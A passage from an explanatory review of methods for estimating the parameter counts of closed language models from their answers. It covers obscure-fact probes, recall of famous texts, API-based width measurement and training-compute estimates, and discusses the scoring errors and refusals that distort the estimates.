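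The replacement models differed in size from the originals. Carlini and colleagues measured a width of 1,536 for babbage-002, compared with 2,048 for babbage. In *Davinci-002*, Microsoft describes davinci-002 as "a smaller, faster model". Because davinci-002's training data runs to September 2021, the scores in the GPT-3 paper would be a poor guide to its parameter count.

There is also a technical obstacle to repeating Gao's comparison. Carlini and colleagues report that in 2023 OpenAI stopped letting users combine the echo option with log-probabilities, a combination that programs had used to score given answers. According to OpenAI's deprecation page, as of November 2026, developers can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, but the page has no mention of the GPT-3 models. Without such an arrangement, anyone checking the comparison has to use scores that researchers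 recorded while the models were still running, such as Gao's own table and the later run by Black and colleagues.

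## Later attempts to infer model size from answers

Gao compared OpenAI's API models with eight others that OpenAI had described in a paper. Developers of closed models now rarely describe a family of models in this way, so anyone estimating a model's size has to compare it with other developers' open models, whose weights can be downloaded and counted. This comparison is less precise, as the one with the FairSeq models showed.

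### Scores that rise without size

Even on HellaSwag, the task that best separated sizes in Gao's table, scores depend on who trained the model. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, compares three model families on it. Gopher, from 2021, needed roughly a tenth of the training compute (the amount of arithmetic that training takes) to reach the same scores as Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023. Compute grows with the amount of training text as well as with model size, so the comparison doesn't isolate size, but it does show that developers can get the same score with very different resources.

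Training has generally improved, and small new models now match large old ones. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites the Densing Law, a trend in which ability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. At that rate, a model judged against reference models a year older would look about 11 times its real size. Li's own example, in which a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter one from 2023, implies a much slower rate.

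The drift varies a lot between tests. Li collected developers' reported scores for their open models and fitted them to size and release date together. In this table, R² is the share of score variation explained by size alone, and the last column shows the gain for models of the same size.

| Test | Open models | R² | Points gained per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 0.520 | 1.99 |
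| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 25 | 0.689 | 0.82 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 30 | 0.705 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.904 | 0.03 |
| Li's factual questions | 93 | 0.910 | 0.09 |

On GPQA Diamond, models of a fixed size gained about 24 points in a year, so the test is useless for estimating a new model's size by comparing its score with those of older models. The two tests on which scores at a fixed size hardly changed both measure factual knowledge, although the SimpleQA figure is based on only ten models.

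### Facts that a model has to store

A model can solve a science problem by reasoning, but it can't work out the year a small museum opened and has to have stored it. If about 500 different years are plausible, storing the right one takes about 9 bits. Earlier research that Li cites found that language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so the number of facts a model knows sets a minimum on its size.

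Nobody can count all the facts in a model, so Li wrote a test of 1,400 questions, with the help of AI tools, and measured how scores rise with model size. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 using six models of increasing ability, from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question belongs to the tier of the first model that could answer it, and the seventh tier holds the questions that none of them could answer. The capital of Norway is in the first tier, the founding year of Eliot, Maine, is in the fifth, and the country where Tadekho Hill is located (Canada) is in the seventh. Another AI model grades the answers, and a model's accuracy is the average of its seven tier scores.

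In the current version of the paper, Li fitted a straight line to the accuracy *A* of 93 open models from 19 developers, with sizes *N* from 0.135 billion to 1,600 billion parameters:

$$A = 0.159\,\log_{10} N + 0.242$$

Solving for *N* gives an estimate of a closed model's size. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% of the questions correctly, so log<sub>10</sub> *N* = (0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159 = 3.67, or about 4,700 billion parameters. Each additional five percentage points of accuracy doubles the estimate.

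Li tested the method by leaving out each open model in turn and predicting its size from the others. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.48, and 72% were within a factor of two. Some were much further off, such as those for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, predicted to have about 490 billion parameters, and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion but was predicted to have about 18 billion. The 90% prediction interval, the range that should contain the true size nine times out of ten, extends a factor of 3.2 in either direction.

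Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their accuracy correlated more strongly with their total number of parameters (R² of 0.67) than with the number used per token (0.41), so Li estimates total size.

### How the scoring changed the estimates

The first version of Li's paper, from April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Two outside researchers then reran the code and found that it did not match the paper.

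In that version, each wrong answer subtracted a point, so a model that guessed at hard questions could score below zero on a tier. According to the paper, such scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero. This raised small models' scores most, because they guess more often. Raising the low end of the line made it flatter, and on a flatter line the same gain in accuracy corresponds to a larger increase in size. This increased the size estimates for the biggest closed models.

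The two researchers also flagged 131 questions as wrong or ambiguous, many of them about people or places that share a name with others. Removing those questions and the floor lowered their estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. They did not trust this estimate either, and took the size of the drop as evidence that the method was too sensitive to scoring choices. But they confirmed that newer models answer no more of these questions correctly than older models of the same size.

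Li accepted the criticism and agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models. AI agents had produced the paper and its code in about four days, without outside review.

Li's revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers, so no score can be negative and the floor has no effect. It also removes 89 ambiguous questions. The new estimate for GPT-5.5 is about 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. To Li's credit, the paper also shows what other scoring rules would have given with the same answers:

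| Points lost for a wrong answer | Floor at zero | R² on open models | Interval factor | GPT-5.5 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no effect | 0.910 | 3.2 | 4.7 trillion |
| 0.25 | yes | 0.936 | 2.6 | 4.1 trillion |
| 0.25 | no | 0.931 | 2.7 | 3.0 trillion |
| 1 | yes | 0.934 | 2.7 | 4.9 trillion |
| 1 | no | 0.830 | 5.4 | 1.5 trillion |
| 2 | no | 0.723 | 9.9 | 0.97 trillion |

The last two rows fit poorly, which is a reason to discount them. The other four rules fit the open models about equally well, but their estimates differ by more than a factor of 1.6. Li chose no penalty because it leaves nothing to tune, which is a fair reason but isn't evidence that 4.7 trillion is right. A good fit on open models is also weak support for an estimate this large. Li had only two reference points above a trillion parameters, the larger at 1.6 trillion, so GPT-5.5 is well beyond the range where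 anyone has checked the line.

Without the penalty, a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer, so a cautious model loses credit for facts it may know. Li's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus models, tested without extended reasoning, rise from 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 1.3 trillion for 4.6, then fall to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li attributes the fall to refusals, which became much more common in the later versions. With a two-point penalty for each wrong answer, the estimate for Opus 4.7 rises to 1.5 trillion.

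The same thing seems to have happened between two of Anthropic's Sonnet models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of fifth-tier questions and Sonnet 4 refused 85%, while overall accuracy fell from 72.6% to 51.1%. On Li's line, those accuracies correspond to about 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters. Refusals are a more believable explanation for the drop than a model 22 times smaller. But Li acknowledges that nobody can directly measure whether a model knows an answer it declines to give, and treats the estimates for such models as lower bounds.

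### Recall of famous texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) also measures memory, but with texts that almost every developer's training data should contain. The 37 texts include *Hamlet*, *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution. Each prompt is a fragment of 4 to 24 words, and the model has to supply the next word. For "be or not to be that is the", the answer is "question". Larger models supply the correct word more often.

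For a fair comparison, the texts must have appeared about equally often in each model's training data. Nikolić couldn't inspect that data, so he checked whether the same texts were easy for different models. They largely were, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 between two models, where 1 would mean that the texts had the same order of difficulty for both. For four obscure texts, the average was only 0.43.

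Nikolić tested each model on 100 fragments of each of six lengths from every text. Each result enters the analysis twice, once as it stands and once after subtracting the model's accuracy on the obscure texts, which makes 444 numbers per model. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, reduces them to the single index *z* that best separates the models. For 19 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the fitted relation between *z* and size in billions of parameters was

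$$N = 41.2\,e^{0.62z}$$

These models have between 8 and 405 billion parameters. When Nikolić left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the rest, every prediction was within a factor of two. These predictions were more accurate than Li's, but they covered far fewer models and a narrower range of sizes.

The method works less well on mixture-of-experts models, for which Nikolić gives only lower bounds. Each bound is either half the formula's estimate or the size of the largest dense model that the target clearly beats, whichever is larger. For 16 open models, the bounds ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size, so no fixed factor can correct them.

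Nikolić argues that such a model can't perform like a dense model larger than its own total size, but one of the 16 did. The formula put WizardLM-2 at 302 billion parameters, although it has 176 billion. Halving the estimate kept the bound valid, so the bounds depend on a safety margin that has worked so far but isn't guaranteed to.

### GPT-4.1: 122 billion or 2.2 trillion

Nikolić treats all closed models as possible mixture-of-experts models, but also reports the formula's raw estimates. This table compares them with Li's method. (Apart from GPT-4.1, the figures in the second column come from putting Li's reported accuracies into the line above.)

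| Model | From obscure facts | From famous texts | Lower bound from famous texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion | 122 billion | 111 billion |
| GPT-4o | 390 billion | 139 billion | 111 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 billion | 572 billion | 405 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 78 billion | 51 billion | 35 billion |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 billion | 99 billion | 49 billion |

For GPT-4.1, the two methods' estimates differ by a factor of 18. Part of the gap could come from the model's design, which OpenAI has not disclosed. If GPT-4.1 is a mixture-of-experts model, the formula for dense models probably underestimates its size. Among the open mixture-of-experts models, the worst raw estimate was too low by a factor of five. Correcting for an error that large would put GPT-4.1 at about 600 billion parameters.

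Guessing could account for another part. When GPT-4.1 did not answer one of Li's harder questions correctly, it gave a wrong answer 98% to 99% of the time rather than refusing. Some guesses will have been right through luck or partial knowledge. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, Li's estimate falls from 2.2 trillion to 1.2 trillion parameters, and the lower end of its interval is about 450 billion. A model with 500 or 600 billion parameters would therefore be barely compatible with both methods, and only if the error in Nikolić's formula were close to its largest known error.

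Training could also affect a model's recall of facts and its recall of text differently. A developer might include many reference works that list obscure facts, or train a model not to reproduce books word for word. Nikolić acknowledges that deliberately suppressing famous texts would make a model look smaller than it is.

For Claude Sonnet 4, the difference is in the opposite direction, with Nikolić's lower bound eight times Li's estimate. The wording of the prompts probably contributes. In questions about researchers, Li tells the model to say so if it doesn't know the person, while Nikolić asks for a best guess in one prompt. The methods also give opposite results on whether Claude Haiku grew or shrank between versions. Nikolić attributes Li's apparent decrease to the penalty for wrong answers, but the decrease persists in Li's revised version, which has no penalty.

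Other methods don't rely on what a model remembers. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) used price and speed to estimate that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, and warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents NightVision, a method for APIs that no longer allow the exact width measurements of Carlini and colleagues. On 32 open models, its estimates of hidden width were off by 23% on average. Its parameter counts were off by about 53% for models with at least 3 billion parameters, provided the width estimate was accurate.

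### Estimates used as data

Studies of how ability grows with model size need a parameter count for every model, but the counts for leading closed models are not public. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 236 questions about language and literature and found no statistically significant link between parameter count and score. Fourteen of the models were open, with between 3 and 671 billion parameters. The other three were Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose sizes are undisclosed.

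Including those three closed models in a correlation requires assigning them sizes, and three very large models can change the result in a sample of 17. Li's interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 1.1 to 11.2 trillion parameters. Li's line gives an estimate of 7.3 trillion for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Li leaves it out of the main results because the model helped to set the tiers, which inflated its score. If the three models score well, assigning them several trillion parameters each would make size look more important than leaving them out would.

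The open models in the same benchmark show that scores may have little to do with size. Foster and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3 and a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model before and after the later training that teaches a model to answer questions. Both models could answer almost nothing before this training and did much better after it, with the same number of parameters.

Estimates of training compute, which people often use to guess at size, have the same weakness. In 2025 Anthropic corrected the writer Ethan Mollick, telling him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not count as a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations (Mollick, quoted in Willison, 2025). In December 2026 the company released more information with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic said that most of its frontier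 models had used no more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and that "in many cases they used considerably less".

Replying to that post, the forum user Vladimir Nesov lowered an earlier guess for the number of parameters that Anthropic's Opus 4 models use for each token, from 650 billion to 450 billion. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained the models with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but now considered a quarter of that more likely. Nesov also halved the assumed amount of training text per parameter. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in use multiplied by the amount of text, so the two changes together reduce the estimated size by a factor of about 1.4.
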